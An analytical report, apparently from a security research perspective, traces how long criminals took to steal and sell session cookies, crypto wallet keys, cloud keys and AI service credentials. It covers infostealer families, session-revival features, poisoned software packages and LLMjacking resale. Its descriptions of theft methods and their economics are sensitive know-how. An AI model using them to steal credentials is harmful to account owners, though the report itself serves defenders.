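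*Phishing campaign targets YouTube creators with cookie theft malware* (Shen, 2021), from Google, gives a similar account of campaigns that the company had been fighting since late 2019. The attackers, recruited on a Russian-speaking forum, offered creators advertising deals, then sent them malware disguised as the product to be advertised. The malware copied the browser's cookies, which the attackers used to take over the creator's channel. They sold channels for between $3 and $4,000, depending on the number of subscribers, or used them to broadcast cryptocurrency scams. Google restored about 4,000 accounts.

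Shen writes that the technique is decades old and that its return "could be due to" wider use of multi-factor authentication. This is a guess, though Shen's company is very well placed to observe the problem. These attackers didn't need the refreshed data that Genesis offered. They ran the malware once and left as few traces as possible, presumably because one live session was enough to seize a channel.

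The best-known case involving purchased cookies is the 2021 theft of source code from the game publisher Electronic Arts. The hackers' representative told Cox, a reporter for Motherboard, that they had bought stolen cookies online for $10 and used them to enter a company channel on Slack, a workplace chat service. By their account, they twice got a login code for the company network by telling IT support there that they had lost a phone at a party. They claimed to have taken 780 GB of data, including the source code of the football game FIFA 21.

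Electronic Arts confirmed the outline of this story, but the price and the source of the cookies are the hackers' own claims. Intel 471 says a member of the group said the cookies came from Genesis. Ten dollars would have been an ordinary price for a bot there, and the seller evidently didn't know or care that this one led into a large company. The cookie got the hackers only as far as Slack, and they still had to talk their way past multi-factor authentication to reach the network.

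### How fast did rivals copy session revival?

In late 2023, infostealer developers began advertising a feature that they said could revive expired Google sessions. If it worked, a log would still give access to Google accounts after their sessions expired. CloudSEK's *Compromising Google Accounts* dates the announcements, and InfoStealers continues the same timeline to the last one.

| Announced in 2023 | By | Weeks since the previous announcement | Weeks since Lumma |
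|---|---|---|---|
| October 20 | An independent developer, on Telegram | – | – |
| November 14 | Lumma | 3.6 | – |
| November 17 | Rhadamanthys | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| December 1 | StealC | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| December 11 | Meduza | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| December 12 | RisePro | 0.1 | 4.0 |
| December 26 | WhiteSnake | 2.0 | 6.0 |

This is the best public measure of how fast rival developers copy one another. The five followers came between three days and six weeks after Lumma, with a median of 27 days. The whole spread, from the original developer to WhiteSnake, took less than ten weeks. Lumma's developers had even tried to keep the method from their rivals, according to SecurityWeek's *Several Infostealers Using Persistent Cookies to Hijack Google Accounts*.

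The followers may not have had to work out the method themselves. InfoStealers' *The 0-day all infostealer groups are exploiting* reports that a developer claimed to have discovered it in October and to have been selling it independently. If several families bought it from him, the table measures how fast a supplier can serve an industry more than how fast competitors can imitate each other, though the result for defenders is much the same.

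Publicity probably helped the feature spread too. InfoStealers' *Breaking through the Infostealer Exploit and the Enigma of Cookie Restoration* notes that Hudson Rock's Alon Gal drew attention to Lumma's announcement on November 20. CloudSEK says the feature became popular because security researchers were posting about it. Rhadamanthys had already copied it before those posts, but the other four did so afterward.

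The median of 27 days is also subject to right truncation. TechTarget dates CloudSEK's post to December 29, three days after the last announcement, so the data omit any family that took two months or never copied the feature. RedLine, Raccoon and Vidar, which had supplied almost all the logs on Russian Market early that year, aren't on the list, though they may have had the feature without announcing it. Sources also disagree on the number of followers, with six in SecurityWeek and five in the timeline. The list shows that some rivals can copy a feature within weeks, but not that most of the market did.

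Lumma's announcement that it could restore expired Google cookies was also an advertisement. Field Effect's *Two infostealers flex new ability to restore expired Google cookies* (2023) reports that Lumma reserved the feature for customers on its Corporate plan, so many users didn't get it at first. Google disputed how long the revived sessions would last. CloudSEK had said that they survived a password change, and Google replied that users could still end them by signing out of the affected browser or removing the device from their account, which can both be true. Google was already interfering by November 24, ten days after the announcement, when Lumma released an update to get around Google's fraud detection.

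Copying a feature is easier than adopting a new kind of credential. In late 2023 these developers all already knew that customers wanted Google sessions, and the feature was supposed to yield more of them from the same infected computers. The six weeks therefore measure how fast infostealer developers copy a feature when they are sure of the demand.

### When did cookies and session tokens reach each milestone?

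Most of the dates below are the latest possible ones. The true dates could be years earlier.

| Milestone | Cookies | Session tokens | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1994 | Mid-1990s | Session tokens had no launch of their own; websites began storing them in cookies |
| First theft | By March 2018, probably in the 2000s | By late 2019, probably much earlier | No dated report of the first case |
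| Dedicated collection | By 2019 (AZORult), probably before March 2018 | By 2019 if collecting all cookies counts; otherwise November 2023 (Lumma) | Whether a rule for cookies is also a rule for the tokens in them |
| Standard collection | Probably by 2020, and by October 2021 at the latest | The same | Reports describe groups of families and don't check each one |
| Separate sale | March 2018, perhaps late 2016 | By June 2021 | Genesis sold cookies as part of a bot |

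The date of the first theft has the weakest evidence. Shen remarks that cookie theft is decades old, which suggests that criminals were doing it around 2000, but gives no case and doesn't say whether malware was involved.

Two sources provide evidence that malware came to collect cookies as standard. The logs that Nurmi and colleagues collected from 14 malware networks in 2019 and 2020 included cookies, although the study doesn't say how many of the networks took them. In October 2021, Shen listed RedLine, Vidar, Raccoon and AZORult among the malware used against YouTube creators and wrote that most of the malware Google saw could steal both passwords and cookies. Because session tokens are usually stored in cookies, their theft became standard at the same time, whether or not developers had considered them. The revival feature had not become standard by the end of 2023.

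Cookies took 22 to 24 years to go from release to separate sale, and session tokens took at most about 27. The other delays in the table can't be calculated because only the latest possible dates are known for the events they separate. Even the order of events is unclear, since Genesis may have begun selling cookies before most infostealers collected them. Its demand for cookies may have encouraged developers to add cookie theft to their infostealers.

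The long delay is also weak evidence that cookies were hard to steal or sell. For most of those years a password was enough to get into an account, so few criminals had a reason to pay for a session. When that changed, the market developed within a few years. Genesis opened in 2018, the YouTube campaigns were under way by late 2019, and attackers used a $10 cookie to get into Electronic Arts' Slack in 2021.

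The dates for separate sale hold only if being able to search for cookies counts as separate sale. Genesis customers could look for bots with cookies, and Intel 471 notes that they could filter by web address to find sessions for workplace services such as Slack, but they still had to buy the whole bot. A stricter test would count only cookies sold by themselves. The hackers' $10 purchase may have been one, but if it came from Genesis it was probably a bot. The first clear case would then be the shop with the AI-written profiles, which was selling single cookies by quantity in November 2026, 32 years after Netscape introduced cookies.

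## How long did crypto wallets take?

A thief who copies a cryptocurrency wallet key only has to sign a transaction that sends the coins to their own address, because the network accepts any payment signed with the right key. With a stolen session token, the thief still has to find something valuable in the account it opens. Wallets therefore show how fast criminals respond to a new credential when they don't need a buyer for it.

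### From Bitcoin to Coinbit

Bitcoin came out in January 2009, and its early users kept their keys in a file on their own computers. On June 16, 2011, *All your Bitcoins are ours…* (Doherty, 2011) reported that Symantec had found malware it called Infostealer.Coinbit, whose only purpose was to find that file and email it to the attacker. A day later, *Pickpocket Targets Wallets at Bitcoin Forum* (Sean, 2011) confirmed the find for another security company, F-Secure, and remarked that the program didn't look very professional. The program looked for the wallet file before it showed the victim a window.

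Coinbit appeared 29 months after Bitcoin's release. It was written only to steal wallets, so the report of it dates both the first collection of wallets by malware and the first malware dedicated to collecting them, though either may have begun earlier. Doherty had also found code on criminal forums that stole the same file by a different method, which suggests several people had the idea at about the same time. CIO's *Symantec Uncovers Bitcoin-Stealing Trojan* mentions a user called Allinvain whose wallet thieves had already emptied.

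For most of those 29 months, there was little worth stealing. A bitcoin first reached a dollar in February 2011 and was worth $16.39 by the time CIO wrote about Coinbit. The delay was only four months if counted from the day a bitcoin reached a dollar.

### Did thieves follow the price or the users?

Doherty expected similar code to appear in other malware, and it did. For *Cryptocurrency-Stealing Malware Landscape*, Litke and Stewart (2014) searched the malware that reached their company, Secureworks, for references to known wallet programs. They grouped similar matches into families and dated the Windows samples by the timestamp in each file, which most malware authors leave unchanged. They found more than 100 families, and every one they analysed targeted Bitcoin.

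CoinDesk's *Nearly 150 Strains of Malware Are After Your Bitcoins* gives Secureworks' exact count and the counts for one and two years earlier. The table lists all three with approximate Bitcoin prices.

| Date | Malware families | New in the past year | Price of a bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2012 | 13 | – | About $5 |
| Early 2013 | 45 | 32 | About $30 |
| Early 2014 | 146 | 101 | About $540 |

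Dark Reading's *More Than 100 Flavors Of Malware Are Stealing Bitcoins* (2014) reports 80 new families in the preceding year instead of 101, so the counts are approximate. By either figure, most of the families were less than a year old.

The growth in new malware families only roughly matched Bitcoin's price. Litke says in CIO's *Bitcoin malware count soars as cryptocurrency value climbs* (2014) that criminals produce more malware as bitcoins gain value, and the biggest jump did come after Bitcoin passed $1,000 in late 2013. But in the last year of the table, the price rose about eighteenfold while the number of new families only tripled. Between Coinbit's discovery and early 2012, the price fell by about two-thirds, and new families still appeared. Litke also says that many of the families date from June 2013, when the price was falling from its April peak, though their developers may have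 started work during the spring boom.

The survey can't separate the price from the number of users, because it has no figures for users. Litke and Stewart even write "price (acceptance)", as if the two were the same thing. For a thief they almost are:

income per infected computer = share of computers with a wallet × coins per wallet × price per coin

The Steam thefts, for example, brought in $27.50 per infected computer. That figure would have doubled to $55 if the computers had held twice as many wallets, or if the coins had been worth twice as much. A developer deciding whether to add wallet theft would care about the number of wallets multiplied by the average value of each, and both grow in a boom.

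A count of families also measures interest better than it measures theft. Some families came from kits that generate malware automatically, and Stewart told Dark Reading that many of the thieves were novices. The most widespread program in the survey was a password stealer from 2009 that sold for about $35 and wasn't built for Bitcoin. By early 2014, then, a thief could get an ordinary infostealer that also stole wallets.

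### How long did wallets in the browser take?

MetaMask, a wallet that runs as a browser extension, gives a second measurement. Consensys' *Eight Years of Evolution* dates MetaMask's launch to July 2016. An infostealer that looks only for Bitcoin's key file won't find MetaMask's keys, so developers had to write new code.

By June 2021, the developers of RedLine had added browser-extension wallets to the malware's targets. Security Boulevard's *Digital artists targeted in RedLine infostealer campaign* (2021) describes attackers who posed as clients and sent infected files to artists selling NFTs, digital tokens that people trade as collectibles. The malware had a list of 12 extension wallets, including MetaMask. One artist wrote that multi-factor authentication had kept the thieves out of one of his apps, but that they had taken every token in his MetaMask wallet, which had no such check.

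This campaign came 59 months after MetaMask's launch, twice the delay for Bitcoin. The actual delay could be shorter, because RedLine had been on sale since February 2020 and its list may be up to 16 months older than the report. Another infostealer may also have had such a list before RedLine did.

The lists of wallets that malware targeted grew quickly. BlackBerry's *Threat Thursday* (2021) found 19 extension wallets on RedLine's list in July 2021, seven more than a June report had, although the two reports may describe different versions of the malware. CloudSEK's *Technical Analysis of the RedLine Stealer* later put the number at more than 40.

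Mars Stealer, a rival of RedLine, targeted 41 wallets, according to WatchGuard's *New Oski Stealer Variant, "Mars Stealer", Targets Credentials, Crypto, and 2FA*. That article dates from around February 1, 2022, when Vumetric published a news report, *Powerful new Oski variant ‘Mars Stealer’ grabbing 2FAs and crypto* (2022). Of the 19 wallets on RedLine's list in July 2021, 17 are also among Mars Stealer's 41. Either one developer copied the other or both worked from the same list of popular wallets. It is uncertain which came first, because researchers first saw Mars Stealer in June 2021, the month before the date of RedLine's list, according to Osipov (2022), in *Exclusive Threat Research*.

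MetaMask is another case for testing whether malware developers respond to a currency's price or a wallet's number of users, but the two are hard to separate here because both rose at about the same time. Consensys' *MetaMask Surpasses 10 Million MAUs* (2021) reports over 10 million monthly users in August 2021, 19 times as many as in July 2020. MetaMask therefore had only about half a million monthly users four years after launch. The RedLine campaign falls within this period of growth, so the small number of users before then could explain why developers took so long. However, the price of ether, the main currency in MetaMask wallets, also rose about tenfold between July 2020 and June 2021.

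January 2018 would be a better test of whether price or the number of users drew malware developers to extension wallets, because ether first passed $1,000 that month, before MetaMask had gained most of its users. An infostealer from that time with a list of extension wallets would show that a high price was enough to attract developers. The lists described here all date from 2021 or later, which is weak evidence that developers waited for more users, but older lists may have gone unreported.

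### When did wallet theft become standard?

By October 2021 at the latest, the leading infostealers routinely targeted wallet files. Recorded Future's *RedLine Stealer Is Key Source of Identity Data for Criminal Shops* (2021) counted Russian Market's listings by the malware that supplied them. Five families accounted for about 1.64 million listings, and RedLine alone for 47% of them. At least three of the five stole wallets. RedLine had functions for both desktop wallets and wallet extensions, and Unit 42 lists Bitcoin wallets among AZORult's targets. Sophos' *Trash Panda as a Service* reports that an update added wallets to Raccoon's targets.

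The true date is probably earlier. CyberArk's *Meet Oski Stealer* lists wallets among "all the typical features" of credential-stealing malware, and the sellers of Oski, the predecessor of Mars Stealer, disappeared in July 2020. However, RedLine's customers could choose what their copy collected, so a malware family that could take wallets may not always have done so by default.

Extension wallets had become a standard target by February 2023, when RedLine and Raccoon were two of the three leading stealer families. RedLine had a list of extension wallets to target, and PCrisk's *Racoon Stealer 2.0 Emerges* reports that Raccoon's second version, released in 2022, targeted almost all desktop and extension wallets.

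The lists have continued to grow. Kynx, an infostealer described in August 2026, lists 65 extension wallets and 19 desktop wallet locations. Doctor Web, a security company, found a Mac trojan with a list of 298 wallets. The length of a list is a poor guide to what the thief earns. In the campaign Osipov examined, Mars Stealer stole from MetaMask more often than from any other extension, and many of the other wallets on such lists are obscure. But if a developer includes hundreds of them, adding each one must take very little work.

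Developers have also added extensions other than wallets to these lists. Mars Stealer's list already included five for login codes and passwords. In 2026 OpenSourceMalware examined an attack that spread through more than 140 malicious packages on npm, a public library of JavaScript code. Besides what it calls "the typical crypto wallet theft", the malware looked for extensions from password managers such as LastPass and 1Password, and from Zapier, a service that connects a user's online accounts to one another. The method developers built for collecting wallet data thus made it easier to target other credentials, including some that give a thief no money directly.

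### Why sell a key to money?

Criminals resell most stolen credentials, but they usually use a stolen wallet key to take the coins themselves. The key is worthless once the coins have moved, whereas several buyers can use the same streaming password for months.

Suppose that a secret gives access to an amount of money V. Getting the money out costs the thief c and a buyer b, including the risk of arrest, and the buyer thinks there is a chance q that the secret is genuine. A sale makes sense for both only if

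q × (V − b) > V − c

A login for a bank account holding $2,000 might be worth only $100 to a thief who has no safe way to move the money and would face costs of $1,900. A specialist with costs of $1,000 and a 50% chance of getting a genuine login would pay up to $500, so any price between $100 and $500 suits both. If a wallet holds $2,000 and neither side has any costs, it is worth $2,000 to the thief but, with the same 50% chance of being genuine, only $1,000 to the buyer, so no price suits both. Even a buyer who fully trusted the thief could only break even.

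For bank accounts, this answers Herley and Florêncio's question of why anyone would sell access to money so cheaply. Stewart made the same comparison in 2014, when he told Dark Reading that laundering money from cards and bank accounts has a "big overhead" and Bitcoin has none. He also thought most Bitcoin thieves worked alone, since a group would have to split the proceeds, and he knew of no police case against one at the time. The FBI's arrest in the Steam case shows the risk of arrest is no longer zero, but c is still low enough to make a sale unlikely.

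Whether a thief sells access to coins or takes them directly can depend on where the owner keeps them. If they are in an account at an exchange, the thief needs a login and often a code from the owner's phone, so selling the account to somebody better equipped may be worthwhile. Genesis Market charged extra for bots with such accounts. If the coins are in a wallet on the infected computer, the thief who runs the infostealer can take them before selling the log. RedLine's control panel made this easy by counting stolen wallets separately from passwords, cards and cookies.

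A wallet locked with a passphrase could be an exception. A thief who gets the file but not the passphrase can't spend the coins, and might sell the file to someone willing to try cracking the passphrase. But Litke and Stewart found that many wallet stealers also recorded keystrokes or monitored the clipboard to capture it.

It is unclear whether any shop has sold stolen wallet keys as a separate product, because nobody seems to have studied the question. Recorded Future mentions "direct use or sale" as ways to make money from the data RedLine stole, but it groups wallet files with passwords and cookies. Criminals clearly did sell the malware separately. A lifetime subscription to Mars Stealer cost $160, according to Osipov.

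The absence of a market is therefore poor evidence that a later kind of credential is safe if thieves can spend it themselves. The malware's lists of what to collect are better evidence.

### When did wallets reach each milestone?

| Milestone | Desktop wallets | Delay since release | Extension wallets | Delay since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | January 2009 (Bitcoin) | – | July 2016 (MetaMask) | – |
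| First theft | By June 2011 (Coinbit) | At most 29 months | By June 2021 (RedLine) | At most 59 months |
| Dedicated collection | By June 2011 (Coinbit) | At most 29 months | By June 2021 (RedLine) | At most 59 months |
| Standard collection | By October 2021, probably by 2020 | At most 153 months | By February 2023 | At most 79 months |
| Separate sale | No confirmed case | At least 215 months if it hasn't happened | No confirmed case | At least 125 months if it hasn't happened |

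Direct access to money seems to have made thieves quick to target a type of wallet once enough people kept enough money in it. It didn't make them quick to target every new wallet, since extension wallets existed for up to five years before RedLine's list. The known dates for dedicated and standard collection are 20 months apart for extension wallets and more than ten years apart for desktop wallets, but most of the desktop gap probably reflects poor records of what infostealers collected between 2014 and 2018.

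## How long did cloud keys take?

Criminals were using stolen cloud keys by 2013, but the earliest known malware written to collect them dates from 2020. Unlike a wallet key, a cloud key gives no direct access to money. It lets its holder use rented computers or read stored data at the owner's expense, which is worth a lot only to a thief who knows how to use that access. Most victims also had no cloud key.

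### Leaked keys and other people's servers

Amazon launched its storage service in March 2006 and began renting out computers that August. Programs that use these services identify themselves with a key, and programmers sometimes accidentally leave the key in code they publish on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code.

In December 2013 a thief used the Amazon key of Luke Chadwick, a programmer in Melbourne, to mine the cryptocurrency litecoin. CoinDesk's *Online Thief Steals Amazon Account to Mine Litecoins in the Cloud* (2013) reports a bill of $3,420. iTnews' *AWS urges developers to scrub GitHub of secret keys* reports $3,493, says Amazon refunded it, and uses the case as an example of what can happen to developers who leave keys on GitHub. Securosis' *My $500 Cloud Security Screwup* is a first-person account of a case a few weeks later, in which Amazon told the customer that his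 key was public on GitHub and that someone seemed to have started servers with it.

By January 2015 thieves had automated the search. Nextgov's *Bitcoin Farmers Grab Amazon Cloud Computing Power* (2015) describes how Andrew Hoffman, a software company founder, accidentally published his keys and removed them within five minutes. The next morning, 140 servers were running on his account and he had a bill of $2,375.

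None of these cases counts as a first theft, because no malware took the keys from an infected computer. They do show that criminals already knew how to make money from cloud keys. A developer deciding whether to make an infostealer look for them would have faced a calculation much like the one for wallets:

income per infected computer = share of computers with a key × chance that the key works × income per working key

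Suppose a working key brings in $500 and half of the keys work. The new rule then earns 25 cents per infection if one computer in 1,000 has a key, and $125 if every second computer has one. These numbers are invented, but the computers that infostealers reached through game cheats and free software were probably much closer to the first case, and programmers' computers are closer to the second.

The keys would also have been hard to sell. Anyone can use a stolen streaming password, but the buyer of a cloud key has to find out what it permits, which may be almost nothing, and then make money from it before the owner notices the bill. The few thieves with those skills could find keys on GitHub for free, and they still can. *Researchers Uncover Thousands of Leaked AWS Keys* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the company Truffle Security found over 9,000 public Amazon keys that still worked.

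### From TeamTNT to Legion

In August 2020, Cado Security's *Team TNT* described the first worm (malware that spreads by itself) its researchers had seen that stole Amazon keys. The worm infected badly configured servers and used them to mine the cryptocurrency Monero. One mining service listed 119 infected systems, and the wallets Cado found had earned about $300, or roughly $2.50 per system if those machines earned all of it. A thief had used Hoffman's single leaked key to get 140 servers overnight, so one good key could have been worth more to TeamTNT than all 119 systems.

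TeamTNT may not have been ready to use the keys, though. Cado sent the group fake keys and hadn't seen anyone try them by the time it published its findings. Cado thought TeamTNT either checked keys by hand or had checking software that didn't work yet. The worm also contained code copied from a rival, and Cado expected other worms to copy its theft of Amazon keys.

A second use for stolen cloud keys was sending spam. In December 2022, Lacework's *AndroxGh0st* reported that nearly a third of the stolen-key incidents the company had seen over the past year were for spam, and it attributed most of those to a program called AndroxGh0st. The program searched the web for sites that exposed their settings by mistake and extracted keys for Amazon and for mail and messaging services. In most cases it then only checked how many emails the account was allowed to send, so that the thief could judge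 whether the key was worth having. In one week of web traffic that Lacework examined, nearly 40% of all detections were searches for such exposed settings.

FBI and CISA's *Known Indicators of Compromise Associated with Androxgh0st Malware* (January 2024) confirmed that the program was still in use and that a network of hijacked machines was by then doing the searching. The agencies had also seen thieves use stolen Amazon accounts to start new servers that looked for more victims, at the account owners' expense.

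A related program, Legion, was for sale on Telegram. Cado Security's *Legion*, from April 2023, lists about 20 kinds of accounts that the program looked for, most of them for sending email or text messages. Two Telegram groups that advertised it had 5,000 members between them, though Cado notes that not all of them will have bought it. Tutorial videos on YouTube reduced the skill a buyer needed. Rippers were active here too. The owner of one group warned its members that the user named in Cado's copy of the program was a scammer.

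AndroxGh0st and Legion take keys from poorly secured websites, so they aren't infostealers in the usual sense. Still, by 2023 anyone could buy a program that collected cloud keys and sorted them by service. Its customers could send spam themselves without buying keys from anyone.

### Why did old Snowflake logins become valuable?

Snowflake stores and analyses large amounts of data for other companies. In 2024 a group that Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, calls UNC5537 logged in to the accounts of many Snowflake customers, copied their data and demanded money. *Snowflake Users Targeted for Data Theft and Extortion* (Pernet, 2024) reports that about 165 organizations lost data. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Breaches Snowflake Customers, Victims Extorted* reports only that 165 organizations were warned that they might be affected.

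The thieves got in with logins that infostealers had stolen earlier, in some cases much earlier. CyberMaterial's *UNC5537 Attacks Snowflake Customers* (2024) reports that Mandiant dated the oldest infection to November 2020, so that login was up to three and a half years old when the thieves used it. Mandiant blamed missing multi-factor authentication, passwords unchanged since the theft, and accounts that accepted logins from anywhere.

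These were ordinary logins, not cloud keys in the strict sense, but they show how a secret can stay underpriced for years. Genesis Market had charged only cents for an extra account. Cloud Security Alliance's *Unpacking the 2024 Snowflake Data Breach* puts the thieves' gains at more than $2 million, an average of over $12,000 for each of the 165 organizations, although most presumably paid nothing. The logins hadn't changed, but somebody had worked out what they opened and searched for more of the same kind.

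How long a stolen credential stays usable depends on when its owner changes it. If owners never change their credentials, working ones accumulate in old infostealer logs, and the first buyer to find a use for them can start with several years' supply. A market can then appear without any change in what infostealers collect.

### What were infostealers taking by 2026?

The best figures on stolen keys come from an analysis by Wiz, a cloud security company owned by Google. IntelFusions' *AWS keys top the secrets infostealers steal, Wiz finds* summarized the analysis in September 2026. Amazon credentials made up 46% of the secrets stolen from infected machines, Google Cloud credentials 13%, various GitHub tokens roughly 10%, and AI platform credentials about 5%, mostly OpenAI API keys. Lumma, RedLine and Vidar caused 85.7% of incidents.

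The data came from NordStellar, which monitors criminal sites for secrets stolen from its customers' computers and supplies them to Wiz so that Wiz can warn its own customers. The sample may therefore lean towards companies that use a lot of cloud services. It also seems to include old thefts. ITPro reports that police disrupted RedLine in October 2024, and RedLine isn't among the leading families in Flashpoint's 2026 count.

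The 46% is a share of secrets, not of victims, so a programmer's laptop with 30 keys counts 30 times and a gamer's computer with none doesn't count at all. The total presumably leaves out ordinary passwords, which would far outnumber everything else. We therefore can't tell from this figure what share of logs contain an Amazon key, and it could easily be less than one in a hundred. Amazon's keys also have a fixed format that software can recognize, which may make them easier to count than other secrets.

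Wiz found that around half of infostealer families collect GitHub credentials, but this figure gives a tiny family the same weight as a leading one. The families that collect these credentials account for at least 85.7% of incidents if Lumma, RedLine and Vidar are all among them, and at most 14.3% if none of the three is.

Even so, the data show cloud keys from ordinary infections reach the criminal market in quantity. Other reports support this. Wiz says the second version of Vidar has a rule for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft describes Mac infostealers that take cloud credentials and developers' keys along with passwords and wallets. The Context.ai case began with a Lumma infection, and Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* says the attackers went on to take Amazon tokens.

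Many of the stolen secrets will expire before anyone can sell them. Amazon's temporary tokens last one to 12 hours, so they would usually expire before a buyer opened the log. Its single sign-on tokens typically last up to 90 days. Its permanent keys, and the tokens that renew a Google Cloud login, generally work until someone revokes them.

### Malware that goes looking for programmers

Few malware victims have cloud keys, but attackers can reach people who are more likely to have them by poisoning software packages. Programmers build software from free packages written by others, and an attacker who takes over a popular one can run malware on the computers of everybody who installs the new version. Nearly all of those victims write software or run servers.

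In August 2025 attackers did this with Nx, a popular tool for building software. The malware posted the secrets it found to public GitHub repositories (project folders of code). GitHub removed the repositories, but Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* found that almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens still worked more than 24 hours later. Nearly 80% still worked a day and a half after that check. The share fell to around 5% only when GitHub cancelled tokens in bulk.

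In a second round, the attackers used the working tokens to make more than 6,700 private repositories public. These came from at least 480 GitHub accounts, an average of 14 each, and two-thirds of the accounts belonged to organizations. One organization had over 700 repositories exposed. Wiz found thousands of working credentials in the exposed repositories.

In 2026, a group called TeamPCP used poisoned packages to steal programmers' credentials, then used those credentials to get into cloud accounts and poison more packages. Wiz's *Cloud Threat Highlights* (2026) estimates that the campaign hit hundreds of organizations in six months. At GitHub, a poisoned add-on for a code editor gave TeamPCP an employee's credentials, which it used to get into the company's internal repositories. Attacks through software suppliers rose from about 10% of the significant incidents Wiz recorded in the second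 half of 2025 to 25% in the first half of 2026. The total number of significant incidents also rose by 60%, so the number of supplier attacks roughly quadrupled.

The number of victims is a poor guide to the number of stolen keys. In March, a compromise of the axios package, which Wiz attributes to North Korea, affected more Wiz customers than any single TeamPCP attack. But the malware only installed a back door and didn't collect secrets automatically, so the attackers got relatively little from most victims.

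On May 12, 2026, TeamPCP published the source code of its worm, Shai-Hulud, as a "gift", and modified versions appeared within days. Most of Lumma's rivals had taken longer to copy its session revival. By September the worm was searching 469 places for credentials, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). Attackers also still use stolen GitHub accounts to look for cloud keys. TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack* reports that in November they used 4,837 accounts to target 61,764 repositories.

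### Did cloud keys ever get a mass market?

| Milestone | Date | Delay since release | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | March 2006 (Amazon) | – | Other providers launched later |
| First theft | By August 2020 (TeamTNT) | At most 173 months | Thieves were using leaked keys by December 2013, after 93 months |
| Dedicated collection | By August 2020 (TeamTNT) | At most 173 months | The worm infected servers; ordinary infostealers may have followed later |
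| Standard collection | Probably by September 2026 | At most 246 months | The Wiz data don't separate written rules from general file sweeps |
| Separate sale | Auctions of corporate cloud access by 2026; no clear case for keys alone | At least 249 months if it hasn't happened | Private sales leave few public traces |

The most informative interval is the 80 months between Chadwick's bill and TeamTNT's worm. Thieves were making money from the keys throughout that time, so a lack of demand can't explain the delay. People who wanted keys could probably get them from GitHub, and infecting random computers was probably a bad way to find more.

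Thieves now collect cloud keys in bulk, but the keys seem to have remained a specialist good. Infostealers' *Dozens of Global Companies Hacked via Cloud Credentials from Infostealer Infections* describes a seller who auctions access to companies' cloud services instead of posting a price. TeamPCP at one point offered about 4,000 stolen private repositories, and together with the extortion group Lapsus$ it asked more than $50,000 for GitHub's internal repositories. Keys also pass between criminals without a visible sale. Wiz found that TeamPCP had stolen a key from a company that Lapsus$ later extorted. It also found that other groups had probably used tokens weeks after TeamPCP stole them. It is unclear whether anyone paid for the tokens.

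Cloud keys vary too much in value to suit a posted price. One key may open a hobby project, while another opens a bank's customer records. A seller who checks the keys can use the valuable ones or ask far more than $10 for them, and the rest stay in the logs. But public price data for cloud keys are so thin that a low-priced trade in checked keys could exist on private channels without appearing in any of these reports. More recently, criminals have used the keys to run language models and sold the access, which is the clearest candidate for a standard product.

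## How did accounts and keys for AI services reach the market?

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, infostealers could already steal its accounts. They already collected passwords and session cookies, which ChatGPT uses like other sites, so nobody had to write a new collection rule. Finding ChatGPT accounts in infostealer logs is therefore weak evidence that criminals wanted them. Much as with cloud keys, thieves were using leaked API keys for AI services well before the first reports of infostealers that looked for them.

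### ChatGPT logins in ordinary logs

The security company Group-IB (2023) searched a year's worth of logs from criminal markets, starting in June 2022, and found 101,134 infected computers with saved ChatGPT logins. ChatGPT didn't exist for the first several months of that period, so the earliest logins were probably for OpenAI's older products, which used the same accounts. SC Media's *ChatGPT credentials snagged by infostealers on 225k infected devices* gives a figure of just under 96,000 for January to May 2023, from a later Group-IB study. If both studies counted the same way, that leaves only about 5,000 for the last seven months of 2022, so there can't have been many logins from before ChatGPT.

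Group-IB found more than 130,000 computers with ChatGPT logins between June and October 2023, 36% more than in the previous five months, according to the news agency AAP.

Group-IB took the growth as a sign of the chatbot's popularity and noted that infostealers "work non-selectively", which the mix of malware families supports. Up to May 2023, Raccoon had taken most of the ChatGPT logins, followed by Vidar and RedLine. The same three families dominated Russian Market early that year. From June to October, Lumma came first with 70,484, while Raccoon and RedLine had fewer than 23,000 each. The ChatGPT logins seem to have come from whichever malware was infecting the most computers, as would be expected if they were collected by accident.

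Group-IB also wrote that ChatGPT accounts had become popular among criminals, but its count can't show that, because someone who pays $10 for a log gets any ChatGPT login in it, whether or not they want it.

### Who wanted stolen AI access?

Check Point's *New ChatGPT4.0 Concerns*, from April 2023, offers better evidence of demand. Since March, four months after ChatGPT's launch, the company had seen more criminals discussing and trading stolen accounts, especially paid ones. OpenAI blocked users in countries such as Russia, China and Iran, who could get around the block with a stolen account.

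Many of these accounts probably came from reused passwords rather than infostealers. Criminals were running long lists of leaked email addresses and passwords through software that tried 50 to 200 of them a minute on OpenAI's site. Check Point doesn't say how many accounts changed hands, and it quotes prices only for upgrades, not for stolen accounts. One seller charged $59.99 to upgrade a customer's own account to the paid version for life, or $24.99 if the customer shared an account. OpenAI charged $20 a month, so the $59.99 upgrade would have paid for itself in three months if it lasted that long. Check Point assumed that the seller was paying OpenAI with stolen cards.

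A different kind of buyer appeared in 2024. *LLMjacking* (Brucato, May 6, 2024) described thieves who stole cloud keys from a badly maintained web server and tried them on the AI models that the victim's cloud provider hosted. Brucato's company, Sysdig, called this LLMjacking, a term that now covers running a language model on a victim's account or key and reselling that access. ChatGPT was then 18 months old, according to Security Boulevard's *Novel LLMjacking Attacks Target Cloud-Based AI Models* (2024).

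The thieves had a script that could test credentials for ten AI services without running a real query. They also seemed to be using software that passes many people's requests through a pool of accounts without revealing the keys. Brucato concluded that they meant to sell access while the account owner paid, though he didn't observe a sale.

He also calculated how much a victim could lose. At the time, Amazon let a customer process up to 500,000 tokens (short pieces of text) a minute with Anthropic's Claude 2, at an average price of $0.016 per thousand. That comes to $8 a minute or, in the worst case, $46,080 a day if a thief reaches the limit around the clock in four regions. Andrew Hoffman's leaked Amazon key had cost $2,375 overnight, so AI models meant that losing the same kind of key could be much more expensive.

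The clearest public case of resale comes from a Microsoft lawsuit. According to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*, Microsoft discovered in late July 2024 that someone was using its customers' API keys to generate illicit content with OpenAI's models. It sued ten unidentified people that December, and TechTarget's *Microsoft targets AI deepfake cybercrime network in lawsuit* dates the public announcement to January 10, 2025.

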